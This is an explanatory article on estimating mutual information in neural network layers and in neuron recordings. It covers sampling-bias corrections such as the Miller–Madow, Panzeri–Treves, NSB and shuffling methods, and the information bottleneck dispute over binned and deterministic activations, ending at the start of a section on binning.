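# Measuring mutual information in neural network activations, and the dispute over the information bottleneck

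## What is mutual information in a layer of activations?

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Neuroscientists have long used it to study how much a nerve cell's firing reveals about what an animal sees, hears or touches. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used it to study how much the numbers inside one layer of an artificial neural network, called activations, reveal about the input and about the correct answer. They have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they did not all measure the same thing.

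An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve, its activation function. The output is the unit's activation. The two activation functions that matter most in this dispute are ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. For a given input, the activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, T. The input is X, and the correct label, such as the digit in a handwritten image, is Y. Analysts usually treat the whole vector T as a single variable, so two inputs share a value of T only if every unit in the layer gives the same activation for both.

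### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets three requirements. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total whether a choice is made in one step or two. He did not rely much on the proof, and thought the definition's real justification was its usefulness.

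Conditional entropy, H(T|X), is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once one knows X. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The two forms are always equal, so X and T give the same amount of information about each other. The value is zero only when X and T are independent.

Shannon used an example to explain why he did not measure the rate of transmission by counting correct symbols. A line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and flips one digit in a hundred. The rate is 919 bits a second, although 990 digits arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second. If the line is so noisy that the output is unrelated to the input, half of the digits will still be correct by chance, but the rate is zero.

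### An example by hand

Suppose a layer has a single ReLU unit that receives one of four equally likely inputs, and the label is whether the input is negative or positive.

| Input X | Probability | Activation T | Label Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | 0 | negative |
| −1 | 1/4 | 0 | negative |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | positive |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | positive |

The activation is 0 half of the time, and 1 or 2 a quarter of the time each. Its entropy is therefore

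H(T) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

The input determines the activation, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T) = 1.5 bits. The input has an entropy of 2 bits. The missing half-bit is the uncertainty about whether the input was −2 or −1, which is 1 bit and occurs half the time.

That half-bit has no bearing on the label, because an activation of 0 always goes with "negative" and the other two always go with "positive". I(T;Y) is therefore the full 1 bit. Suppose instead that the task is to tell odd inputs from even ones. I(X;T) is still 1.5 bits because the layer is the same, but an activation of 0 now leaves the label undecided, so I(T;Y) drops to 0.5 bits. You can't tell from I(X;T) alone whether a layer has lost something useful.

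The layer could discard more information about the input and still preserve the labels of the original task. If it also gave inputs 1 and 2 the same activation, I(X;T) would fall to 1 bit while I(T;Y) stayed at 1 bit. Any layer with I(X;T) below 1 bit would make some labels unrecoverable. The information bottleneck theory of deep learning holds that training pushes layers in this direction, and its proponents track the process on the "information plane", a plot of I(X;T) against I(T;Y).

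### Processing cannot add information

Much of the later argument turns on two properties of mutual information. One is the data processing inequality. A layer computes its activations from those of the layer before and from nothing else, so whatever one layer has lost, no later layer can restore. In the example, the next layer receives a 0 for both −2 and −1, and no choice of weights will separate them again. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write the result for a network with layers T₁, T₂ and so on up to T_L as two chains:

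H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_L)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_L;Y)

The same rule applies in neuroscience, where a processed version of a neural response cannot contain more information about the stimulus than the original response. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* adds that the best possible decoder cannot do better on the processed version than on the original.

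The inequality compares layers at one moment in training and does not limit how I(X;T) for a single layer changes over time. That value can rise or fall from one pass through the data to the next, because each update changes the weights and therefore the function the layer computes.

### A change of coordinates makes no difference

The other property is invariance. Mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation of T, such as doubling every activation, rotating the vector, or passing each number through tanh. These transformations keep different values different, so one can recover the original vector from the transformed one.

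The entropy of a continuous variable depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Shannon noticed that a change of coordinates shifts both entropies in the formula by the same amount, so their difference, the mutual information, does not change. *Estimating the amount of information conveyed by a population of neurons* (2011), a review of methods for neural recordings, concludes that the information is more fundamental than either entropy.

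Invariance also means that mutual information does not depend on how far apart activations are. Two inputs whose activations differ only in the tenth decimal place count as fully distinct, just as they would if the activations were 0 and 1. Mutual information also does not reflect how hard the information is to use. It is an upper limit on what any decoder could extract, and *MINT*, a 2025 paper on software for analysing neural recordings, lists this generality as an advantage. The rest of a particular network may extract far less. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that a layer can contain everything needed to determine the label while the layers after it cannot extract it, so the network still classifies badly.

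### Where the randomness comes from

Entropy is calculated from probabilities, and in a living brain many of these come from variability in the neurons themselves. A neuron usually responds differently when an animal sees the same picture twice. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (2006) gives several reasons: noise inside the cell, the limited time over which the response builds up, and stimulus features the experimenter has not accounted for. Neuroscientists call H(T|X) the noise entropy, where T is the neural response and X is the stimulus. To measure it, they present one stimulus many times and record how much the responses vary. They get the mutual information by subtracting the noise entropy from the total entropy of the responses to a long run of varied stimuli.

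A standard trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations. H(T|X) is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to I(X;T) = H(T). Geiger's review starts from this fact, and so does *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), an attempt to measure information in networks without arbitrary settings. Shannon used the term "distortion", rather than noise, for the effect of a channel that always turns the same signal into the same output. One can undo distortion in principle whenever no two signals lead to the same output.

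The only remaining randomness is in which input arrives, and the network does not determine that. I(X;T) can therefore change even when the function a unit computes stays the same. If the ReLU unit from the earlier example receives −2 and −1 with probability 3/8 each, and 1 and 2 with probability 1/8 each, I(X;T) falls from 1.5 bits to about 1.06. It is 1 bit if only 1 and 2 occur, with equal probability, and zero if only −2 and −1 occur.

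Experimenters who work with animals also have to choose an input distribution. In *High Stimulus-Related Information in Barrel Cortex Inhibitory Interneurons*, a 2015 study of neurons that respond to whisker movements, the probability of each stimulus is its share of the trials, which the experimental design largely determines. Shannon removed the dependence on this choice by defining the capacity of a channel as the largest mutual information that any input distribution can produce. For the ReLU unit, with its three possible activations, the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The studies at the centre of the dispute over neural networks instead report I(X;T) for one fixed input distribution.

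The experiment that began the dispute, in Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby's *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), used a small synthetic classification problem with 4,096 possible inputs and treated all of them as equally likely. H(X) is then exactly 12 bits, so I(X;T) cannot exceed 12 bits in any layer. For larger problems, Geiger describes two common conventions. One treats the inputs as continuous, which makes the exact I(X;T) infinite for many ordinary networks. The other gives each of the N examples in a dataset the probability 1/N. I(X;T) can then be at most log₂ N, and most networks reach exactly this maximum because they give different activations to any two different examples. In such a network, doubling the number of distinct examples adds one bit to I(X;T), whatever the network has learned.

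### Target quantity, estimator and estimate

A plotted value of "mutual information" can also be ambiguous because many papers use the same symbol for the target quantity and its estimate. The target quantity is the exact value of I(X;T) for a network with given weights and a stated distribution of inputs. An estimator is a procedure that computes a number, the estimate, from recorded activations. Geiger writes the estimate as Î(X;T) to distinguish it from the target.

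An estimate can be wrong because the analyst has too few samples, the error neuroscientists learned to correct first, or because the procedure measures a different quantity. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran all 4,096 inputs through the network, so they had no sampling error. But they binned the activations, dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and recording only the interval into which each activation fell. They therefore computed the exact information between the input and the binned activations, although the network itself does not bin anything. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) objected that the true I(X;T) in a deterministic network of this kind, with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, is constant when the inputs are discrete. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy wrote that "there is nothing here to estimate", since the answer is log₂ N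 (12 bits in this case) and can be known without examining the network.

Because of this gap, estimates can violate the data processing inequality. Suppose two inputs give activations of 0.95 and 0.98 in one layer. Both fall into the top interval, so the binned layer does not distinguish them. A unit in the next layer may magnify the difference until the two activations land in separate intervals, and the measured information then increases with depth. The exact information does not increase, because the next layer uses the activations themselves, not the intervals. Geiger reports such a case from other researchers' experiment, in which a two-unit layer had a lower estimate than the twelve-unit layer after it throughout training. He concludes that plots from different estimators are not directly comparable, even when their axes have the same labels.

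A method that avoids bins must still define the quantity it estimates. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* groups inputs by which units are active, so the network determines the groups rather than the analyst, and measures how much information this activation pattern gives about the label. According to the paper, the exact value of this quantity can be larger or smaller than I(T;Y). An estimate from a finite dataset covers only the patterns that occur in the data, which can also raise or lower the value.

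A plotted value of I(X;T) can fall during training for different reasons. For example, a layer might at first give four equally likely inputs four different activations, each in its own interval, so that the exact and binned values are both 2 bits. Later, the plotted value is 1.5 bits. Two inputs may now have identical activations, as in the ReLU example, so the target quantity has fallen too. Their activations may instead have moved from 0.70 and 0.85 to 0.95 and 0.98, which share an interval, so the estimate has fallen but the target is still 2 bits. Or the activations may not have moved, and the analyst changed the estimator by redrawing the intervals to suit the layer's current range. All three produce the same point on the plot, so the plot alone doesn't show which one happened.

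## Why do small samples distort measured information, and how is it corrected?

The formulas for entropy and mutual information need the true probabilities, but an experimenter has only counts. The simplest method, called the plug-in estimator, divides each count by the number of samples and uses the resulting frequencies as the probabilities. Besides random error, this method has a systematic error that neuroscientists call limited-sampling bias. On average the entropy estimate is too low, and for a noisy neuron the information estimate is usually too high. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) reports that the bias is occasionally as large as the quantity the experimenter wants to measure. Averaging over many similar neurons does not help, because the errors mostly have the same sign.

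### Why the plug-in entropy is too low

When a fair coin is tossed twice, the two tosses agree half of the time. The observed frequencies are then 1 and 0, so the plug-in entropy is zero. The other half of the time it is 1 bit, the true value. The estimate therefore averages 0.5 bits, and no pair of tosses can give more than 1 bit to offset the zeros.

With more possible outcomes, some never turn up. If a neuron has 16 equally likely responses and the experimenter records 20 trials, about 4.4 of the 16 are missing on average, and the plug-in estimator gives each a probability of zero. The responses that do occur have uneven counts by chance. Both effects make the neuron look more predictable than it is.

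The error has a simple approximate size, and Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives a short route to it. Write pᵢ for the true probability of response i and fᵢ for its observed frequency. A little algebra shows that

plug-in entropy = H(T) + Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ) log₂ pᵢ − Σ fᵢ log₂ (fᵢ / pᵢ)

The middle term averages to zero because each observed frequency equals the true probability on average. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observed distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average unless only one response is possible.

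When every response has occurred many times, this divergence is close to Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, divided by 2 ln 2. The average of (fᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N for N independent samples, so each term of the sum averages (1 − pᵢ)/N. Adding up K possible responses gives (K − 1)/N, and therefore

average plug-in entropy ≈ H(T) − (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

George Miller published this result in 1955, and adding the missing term back is known as the Miller–Madow correction. To this order, the error depends only on the number of samples and the number of responses that can occur, not on how probable each response is. For the coin, the formula gives an error of 0.36 bits instead of the true 0.5, because it is an approximation for large N.

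### Why measured information is too high

Both entropies in the formula I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) come out too low. The errors do not cancel because the experimenter estimates H(T) from all the trials, but estimates the noise entropy H(T|X) for each stimulus from that stimulus's trials alone.

Suppose there are S stimuli and that stimulus x can produce Kₓ different responses. With Nₓ trials, its entropy comes out too low by (Kₓ − 1)/(2Nₓ ln 2). It contributes to the average with weight Nₓ/N, so Nₓ cancels and the total error in H(T|X) is the sum of (Kₓ − 1) over the stimuli, divided by 2N ln 2. Subtracting one entropy from the other leaves

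bias of I(X;T) ≈ [ Σₓ (Kₓ − 1) − (K − 1) ] / (2N ln 2)

If every stimulus can produce every response, the bracket becomes (S − 1)(K − 1). Treves and Panzeri derived the bias for this simpler case in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples* (1995) and proposed subtracting it from measured values. In a 1996 paper, they extended the result to responses that only some stimuli can produce.

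Take 8 stimuli, 20 trials of each, and 16 possible responses, and let the neuron ignore the stimulus completely. The true information is zero. The error in H(T) is 15/(2 × 160 × ln 2), or about 0.07 bits, but the error in H(T|X) is eight times as large, about 0.54 bits. The experimenter will therefore measure, on average, about

105 / (2 × 160 × ln 2) ≈ 0.47 bits

from a neuron that conveys nothing. The most that any neuron could convey about 8 equally likely stimuli is 3 bits. An error of half a bit in a noise entropy of about 4 bits may look tolerable, but here it accounts for the whole of the measured information. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, therefore advise testing any correction on information as well as on entropy.

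The bias depends most on the number of trials per stimulus relative to the number of possible responses. In a simulation that Ince and colleagues report, with 256 possible responses, the bias of the plug-in estimate became negligible only at about 8,000 trials per stimulus, or 32 for each possible response. Few experiments on animals last long enough to collect that many trials.

Bias can also lead researchers to the wrong answer to a scientific question. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all alike, and neuroscientists have long argued over whether the timing of spikes matters or only their number. A short recording divided into eight time bins, each holding at most one spike, has 9 possible counts but 256 possible patterns. With 8 stimuli and 1,000 trials of each, the formula gives a spurious 0.005 bits for the count and 0.16 bits for the pattern, if every stimulus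 can produce every pattern, so timing would appear to carry extra information even if it carried none.

### Subtracting the expected error

The most direct correction is to calculate the bias from the formula and subtract it. This requires knowing how many different responses each stimulus can produce, but the experimenter has seen only those that occurred in the sample.

Assuming that every stimulus can produce every response can make the correction too large. Suppose that in the example above each stimulus can produce only 4 of the 16 responses. The bracket in the formula is then 8 × 3 − 15 = 9, and the bias is 0.04 bits. An experimenter who assumes that all 16 are possible will subtract 0.47 bits, most of it real information. Counting only the responses that occurred makes the correction too small, because with few trials some possible responses are still unseen.

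Panzeri and Treves proposed a compromise. For each stimulus, they assume some number of possible responses, calculate how many of those should appear in the available trials, and adjust the assumed number until the expected count matches the observed one. They must also guess how probability is spread across the responses, but this guess affects only the correction, and the information is still estimated from the data.

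They tested the method on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response bins. The plug-in estimate needed about 256 trials per stimulus to reduce its sampling error to the few per cent lost through binning. The corrected estimate needed about 16. Subtracting a correction based on either of the two obvious guesses was little better than making no correction, because many bins in this simulation were empty for some stimuli.

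The method stops working when there are fewer trials per stimulus than possible responses. The formula is the leading term of a series in powers of 1/N, and for very small N the later terms grow so quickly that the series no longer approximates the error. The formula also assumes independent samples. If neighbouring samples resemble each other, the error still shrinks roughly as 1/N, but the formula no longer gives its size.

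### Extrapolating to infinite data

An analyst can avoid counting responses by measuring how the estimate changes with the amount of data. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, did this for a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. They calculated the plug-in entropy from different fractions of the recording and fitted the curve

plug-in entropy = H + a/N + b/N²

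The constant H is the extrapolated value for infinite data. A common version applies the same curve to information and uses three sample sizes: the full dataset, the average of its two halves, and the average of its four quarters. Three values determine the three unknowns exactly, and solving for the constant gives

corrected value = (8 × full − 6 × halves + quarters) / 3

The large weights of opposite sign are a weakness of the method, since they can magnify random differences between the three estimates.

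Strong and colleagues divided the spike train into 3-millisecond bins and treated each stretch of bins as a "word". For 30-millisecond words, the correction was below one part in a thousand. For 100-millisecond words, there were roughly 200,000 words with appreciable probability, and seeing each of them even once would take more than three hours of recording. The term in 1/N² was no longer small, and the extrapolation became unreliable.

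They could detect this failure independently with a method from the physicist Shang-keng Ma. The probability that two randomly chosen samples are identical is Σ pᵢ², and −log₂ of that probability cannot exceed the entropy. Counting identical pairs therefore gives a lower bound on the entropy, and small samples distort this bound less than they distort the plug-in estimate. For words about 100 milliseconds long, the plug-in entropy fell below the bound, which a correct value cannot do. From the shorter words, Strong and colleagues estimated that the neuron transmitted 78 bits per second, about half the entropy of its spike train. They could rely on that figure because the entropy per second had settled into a regular trend before the sampling failed.

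### Two kinds of shuffling

Neuroscientists use "shuffling" for two different procedures. In the older one, they pair responses with stimuli at random, which destroys any real relationship between the two. Any information they still measure with the plug-in estimator must be spurious, so they subtract some or all of it from the original value.

However, shuffling also changes the bias. If each stimulus produces its own small set of responses, shuffling spreads the responses across all the stimuli. This raises every Kₓ in the formula and makes the shuffled information larger than the bias of the original data. Panzeri and Treves accept the method only when every stimulus can produce every response and the experimenter has simply binned the responses. The method can fail badly for a deterministic network. If N different inputs each appear once and give N different activation vectors, the shuffled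 data still contain one vector per input. The original and shuffled information both equal log₂ N, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero.

The newer procedure, which Montemurro, Senatore and Panzeri (2007), in *Tight data-robust bounds to mutual information combining shuffling and model selection techniques*, introduced for groups of neurons, leaves the stimuli alone. It takes the trials of a single stimulus and shuffles each neuron's responses among them, so that each neuron keeps its own response probabilities but no longer varies together with the others. The analyst then calculates the noise entropy of the shuffled data in two ways. One is the plug-in estimate from the shuffled patterns, H_sh. The other, H_ind, comes from multiplying the probabilities of the individual neurons. With infinite data the two are equal, so their difference can go into the formula without changing the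 answer:

I_sh = H(T) − [ H(T|X) − H_sh + H_ind ]

With limited data, H_sh is too low by about as much as H(T|X), because both depend on counts of whole patterns. Most of the error therefore cancels. H_ind has little error, since the probabilities for one neuron are much easier to estimate. The correction slightly increases random variation. Ince and colleagues add that the method works well when the neurons are only weakly correlated, as neurons recorded together often are. The units of a network layer may be more strongly correlated, because they all receive the same activations from the layer before.

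### A prior that leaves the entropy open

The corrections so far adjust the plug-in estimate, whereas a Bayesian estimator starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible response distribution before any data arrive. The usual priors come from the Dirichlet family and have one adjustable number, β. When estimating probabilities, choosing β is equivalent to adding β imaginary observations to the count of each response. Setting β = 0 gives the plug-in estimator, and setting β = 1 makes every distribution equally likely in advance, which seems neutral.

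Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2002), in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, showed that this prior strongly favors certain entropy values. When the number of possible responses, K, is large, nearly all distributions drawn at random with the same β have almost the same entropy. For 1,000 possible responses, the entropy could lie anywhere from 0 to about 10 bits, but its standard deviation for any single β is at most about 0.6 bits, and much smaller for most values of β. Until the data are plentiful, the choice of β therefore determines the entropy estimate. The error bars are also misleading. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) points out that they are narrow because the prior is narrow, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

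Their solution, now called the NSB estimator, mixes all values of β, weighted so that every entropy between 0 and log₂ K is about equally likely before any data are seen. The data then shift the weight toward some values of β, mainly through how many samples coincide. The birthday problem shows the principle. In a group of about 23 people, two are likely to share a birthday, so someone who did not know the length of the year could estimate it from the coincidences in a fairly small group. The sample needs to be only about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities.

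In tests with 1,000 possible responses, the NSB estimate was within about 10% of the true entropy after 30 samples. *Entropy and information in neural spike trains* (Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, 2004) later used a simulated spike train with an entropy of 13.57 bits. The NSB estimate was correct within its error bars from about 100 samples, whereas extrapolation needed about 10,000.

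The same study applied the estimator to recordings from a fly that a motor rotated outdoors among bushes, repeating the same sequence of movements 196 times. The NSB and extrapolated values agreed for short words. Extrapolation failed for longer words, but the NSB estimate stayed steady as the number of samples increased. This is encouraging, but a steady estimate can still be wrong, and there was no reliable value to check it against for the longer words.

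The estimator still relies on an assumed prior, which poorly fits distributions with a long tail of rare responses. For these distributions, the estimate can fall well short of the true entropy, though it is always better than the plug-in estimate. When the frequency of a response was inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in a language, the 2002 estimates were off by about two of their own standard deviations between 100 and 1,000 samples. The original method also requires a known, finite number of possible responses. According to the 2004 study, the estimate approaches a limit as that number grows, so a generous upper bound may be enough.

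### What no correction can achieve

Paninski proved that no unbiased estimator of entropy or mutual information exists. Any estimator's average result over all possible samples of size N is a polynomial in the true probabilities. Entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so the average can't equal the true entropy for every distribution.

Paninski also examined the case where an analyst uses finer bins as more data come in, so that N and K grow together. The plug-in, Miller–Madow and jackknife estimators then stay biased however large N becomes. (The jackknife recalculates the estimate with each sample left out in turn and uses the changes to correct for bias.) Their random scatter shrinks, so repeated estimates cluster tightly around a wrong value. Error bars that reflect only this scatter will usually miss the true value, and Paninski thought that many published ones were misleadingly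 small. He asked authors to report both N and K.

Paninski's own estimator is designed to limit the worst-case error. Many entropy estimators count how many responses occurred once, how many occurred twice, and so on, and multiply each count by a fixed coefficient. Paninski used a computer to find the coefficients that minimize an upper bound on the error over all distributions. In a test with 50 samples and 200 possible responses, the largest error was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in method's. The older estimators did better when the true entropy was close to zero, because they tend to underestimate entropy and there is little room to underestimate a value near zero.

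These results are in some tension with the success of the NSB estimator with very few samples. Paninski showed that no estimator can be reliable for every distribution when N grows no faster than K raised to a fixed power below one. Nemenman and his co-authors accept this kind of limit, but argue that their method works for the distributions that neurons produce. A separate test would have to establish whether it works for the activations of a network layer.

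### Which correction to use

In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) compared the Panzeri–Treves, extrapolation, NSB and Paninski corrections with the newer form of shuffling. They recommended combining that shuffling with any one of the other four. This gave unbiased values with acceptable scatter even when there were no more trials per stimulus than possible responses.

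Ince and colleagues describe a simulation in which eight neurons responded to 13 stimuli, with the firing probabilities of real neurons in the part of a rat's brain that receives signals from its whiskers. All the corrections improved on the plug-in estimate, and NSB was especially effective. Once the analysts added shuffling, the remaining errors were much smaller and hardly depended on which correction they used. They preferred to combine shuffling with the Panzeri–Treves formula because it takes so little computing time.

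| Method | What it relies on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Panzeri–Treves subtraction | Independent samples and a good count of possible responses | Fewer trials per stimulus than responses |
| Extrapolation | An error that follows a/N + b/N² | Long words or many units, where most patterns are rare |
| Shuffling stimuli | Every stimulus can produce every response | Different stimuli produce different responses |
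| Shuffling within a stimulus | Weak correlation between neurons | Strong correlation |
| NSB | Probabilities that fall off roughly as the prior expects | Long tails, or too few coincidences |
| Paninski's bound | A known limit on the number of responses | Low entropies, where simpler methods do better |

All of these methods add random variation, so correction is not always worthwhile. If the aim is only to test whether a response depends on the stimulus, Ince and colleagues advise comparing uncorrected values, because the bias does not affect a properly constructed test and the extra variation makes a real effect harder to detect.

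### Many units at once

Eight neurons that each either fire or stay silent have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, so even the recommended combination needs about 256 trials per stimulus. Twenty such neurons have 1,048,576 patterns, and running that many trials at one per second would take about twelve days per stimulus.

Suppose twenty units are independent and each is on half of the time, so their joint entropy is exactly 20 bits. A recording of 1,000 samples contains at most 1,000 different patterns, so the plug-in entropy cannot exceed log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits. The estimate will almost always be very close to that limit, because the expected number of matching pairs among the samples is only about 0.5, and each pair lowers the estimate by 0.002 bits. Any layer with high enough entropy, whether 20 bits or 200, would give practically the same estimate.

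The standard corrections barely help. If all 1,000 patterns are different, they give the following results:

| Estimator | Estimated entropy (true value: 20 bits) |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 9.97 bits |
| Miller–Madow, counting observed patterns | 10.69 bits |
| Extrapolation from full, half and quarter samples | 11.30 bits |
| Jackknife | 11.41 bits |

Paninski derived the general result that, with far too few samples, the Miller–Madow correction recovers only about 0.7 bits and the jackknife about 1.4, no matter how many bits are missing. Using the true number of patterns in the Miller–Madow formula makes the error worse, because the correction then adds 756 bits. Reducing the plug-in error to 0.1 bits would take about 7.6 million samples, and that number doubles with each additional neuron.

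The NSB estimator is at the edge of its range here, since the square root of 2²⁰ is 1,024. If exactly one pair of samples coincides, Nemenman and colleagues' approximation for large numbers of responses gives an entropy of about 20.6 bits, with an uncertainty of more than a bit. But there is roughly a 60% chance that no pair coincides, in which case the data provide almost no basis for estimating the entropy. For wider layers, researchers have turned to estimators that use distances between samples or train a second neural network, which require their own assumptions.

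### Opposite errors in a deterministic network

The upward bias of information comes from the noise entropy, which is zero in a deterministic network. Every Kₓ in the bias formula is then 1, and only the error in H(T) remains:

bias of I(X;T) ≈ −(K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

The measured I(X;T) is therefore too low. Paninski criticised earlier claims that the plug-in estimate of information is always too high. Those claims do not account for cases like this one, where only a few of the possible combinations of the two variables ever occur.

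The estimate of the information about the label, I(T;Y), has its usual upward bias. Many inputs share a label, so T still varies when Y is fixed, and the analyst has to estimate H(T|Y) from the samples of one label at a time. Suppose a binned layer has 16 possible patterns, there are two labels, and every pattern can occur with both. With 100 samples, the estimate of I(X;T) is on average about 0.11 bits too low, and the estimate of I(T;Y) is too high by the same amount. On the information plane, where I(X;T) runs along the horizontal axis, the layer therefore appears too far left and too high, as if it had discarded more of the input and kept more about the label than it really has.

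The upward error requires that different labels can share a pattern. If each pattern can occur with only one label, I(T;Y) equals H(Y), and its plug-in estimate is slightly too low, as plug-in estimates of entropy are.

The distortion is extreme with twenty fair binary units. If the label is a coin toss unrelated to the input, the true I(T;Y) is zero. But if 1,000 samples give 1,000 different patterns, each pattern occurs with only one label in the data, and the plug-in estimate of I(T;Y) is close to 1 bit, the maximum. The estimate of I(X;T) from the same data is 9.97 bits, while the true value is 20 bits.

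These errors can also change during training, because they depend on how many patterns the layer uses. If the binned layer in the smaller example went from 16 patterns to 4, both errors would shrink from 0.11 to about 0.02 bits. The estimate of I(T;Y) would drop by 0.09 bits even if the true value stayed the same, and any real fall in I(X;T) would look 0.09 bits smaller than it was.

All of this applies only if the recorded inputs are a sample from a larger population. Giving each example a probability of 1/N removes sampling error by definition, but the result describes only that dataset. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used every possible input in their 12-bit task, so limited-sampling bias cannot explain the fall in I(X;T) they reported.

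## Why do deterministic networks need bins or added noise?

The exact I(X;T) of a deterministic network is usually either infinite or fixed by the number of inputs, so it cannot show what the network learns. Instead, analysts measure the information in binned activations, or in activations with noise added for the analysis.

### Why the exact value is infinite

Suppose the input X is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each of its binary digits is an independent fair coin toss and carries 1 bit of information. A tanh unit with a non-zero weight gives a different activation T for every input, so the exact activation determines every digit. There are infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite.

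The entropy of a continuous variable, called differential entropy, is defined with an integral instead of a sum and can be negative. A variable spread evenly over an interval of length a has a differential entropy of log₂ a, which falls to −∞ as a approaches zero. Once the input X of a deterministic network is known, a layer's activation T is a single point, an interval of length zero, so its differential entropy h(T|X) is −∞. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, point out that the mutual information I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) is therefore infinite when h(T) is finite.

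This argument requires the activations to have a continuous distribution, and often they do not. If a layer has three units but the layer before it has only two, the activation vectors lie on a surface inside a three-dimensional space and have no density there. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a theorem that covers such cases. It has two conditions:

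- At least part of the input's distribution has a probability density that is continuous on a compact set, meaning a bounded region that includes its boundary. The rest of the distribution can take any form.
- The activation function either has a continuous derivative that is positive everywhere, or is bi-Lipschitz, which means that it never stretches or shrinks the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor.

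I(X;T) is then infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights. Exceptions, such as setting all the weights to zero, have zero probability when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. Tanh meets the second condition because its slope is always positive. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, meets it because it is bi-Lipschitz.

The proof uses the information dimension, which describes how quickly entropy grows as a variable is rounded more finely. Halving the rounding step adds about 1 bit of entropy for a continuous variable on a line and about 2 bits for one spread over a plane. Amjad and Geiger show that a layer's information dimension is at least the width of the narrowest layer up to that point, counting the input as a layer. The weights almost never reduce the dimension below that width, and the activation function leaves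 it unchanged. The entropy of the rounded activations therefore grows without limit as the rounding gets finer. Knowing the input removes all of that entropy at any level of rounding, so the mutual information between the input and the activations is infinite.

ReLU does not meet the condition, because it gives all negative numbers the same output. Two ReLU units can produce a function that is flat, then rises, then is flat again. If the inputs all fall on the two flat parts, the output has two values, and I(X;T) is 1 bit when they are equally likely. If a continuous range of inputs falls on the slope, I(X;T) is infinite. It is also infinite for a single ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed with mean zero, because the unit turns the negative half of the inputs into zero but leaves the positive half unchanged.

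The mutual information here is known to be infinite, so, as Amjad and Geiger stress, the problem is not that it is hard to compute. A finite estimate from a sample therefore reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

### Why a finite dataset does not help

Real inputs are discrete, so their entropy is finite. A 28-by-28 image with 256 grey levels per pixel has an entropy of at most 6,272 bits. Most analysts treat the N examples in their dataset as the only possible inputs, so I(X;T) is usually log₂ N.

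For a given dataset, the exact mutual information can change only when two inputs that had different activations come to share one, or when two that shared an activation come to have different ones. As the weights vary, it therefore stays constant over wide ranges and then jumps. Nearly all small changes to the weights leave it unchanged, including those that greatly improve the network's predictions.

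The information about the label is no more useful. If each activation vector comes from only one input, it contains as much information about the label as the input does, so I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y). Every layer therefore has the same position on the information plane, whether the network is fully trained or untrained with random weights. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call these quantities vacuous in deterministic networks.

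### What binning changes

Binning replaces T with a different variable, Bin(T), whose information is finite and varies with the weights, but also depends on the bins.

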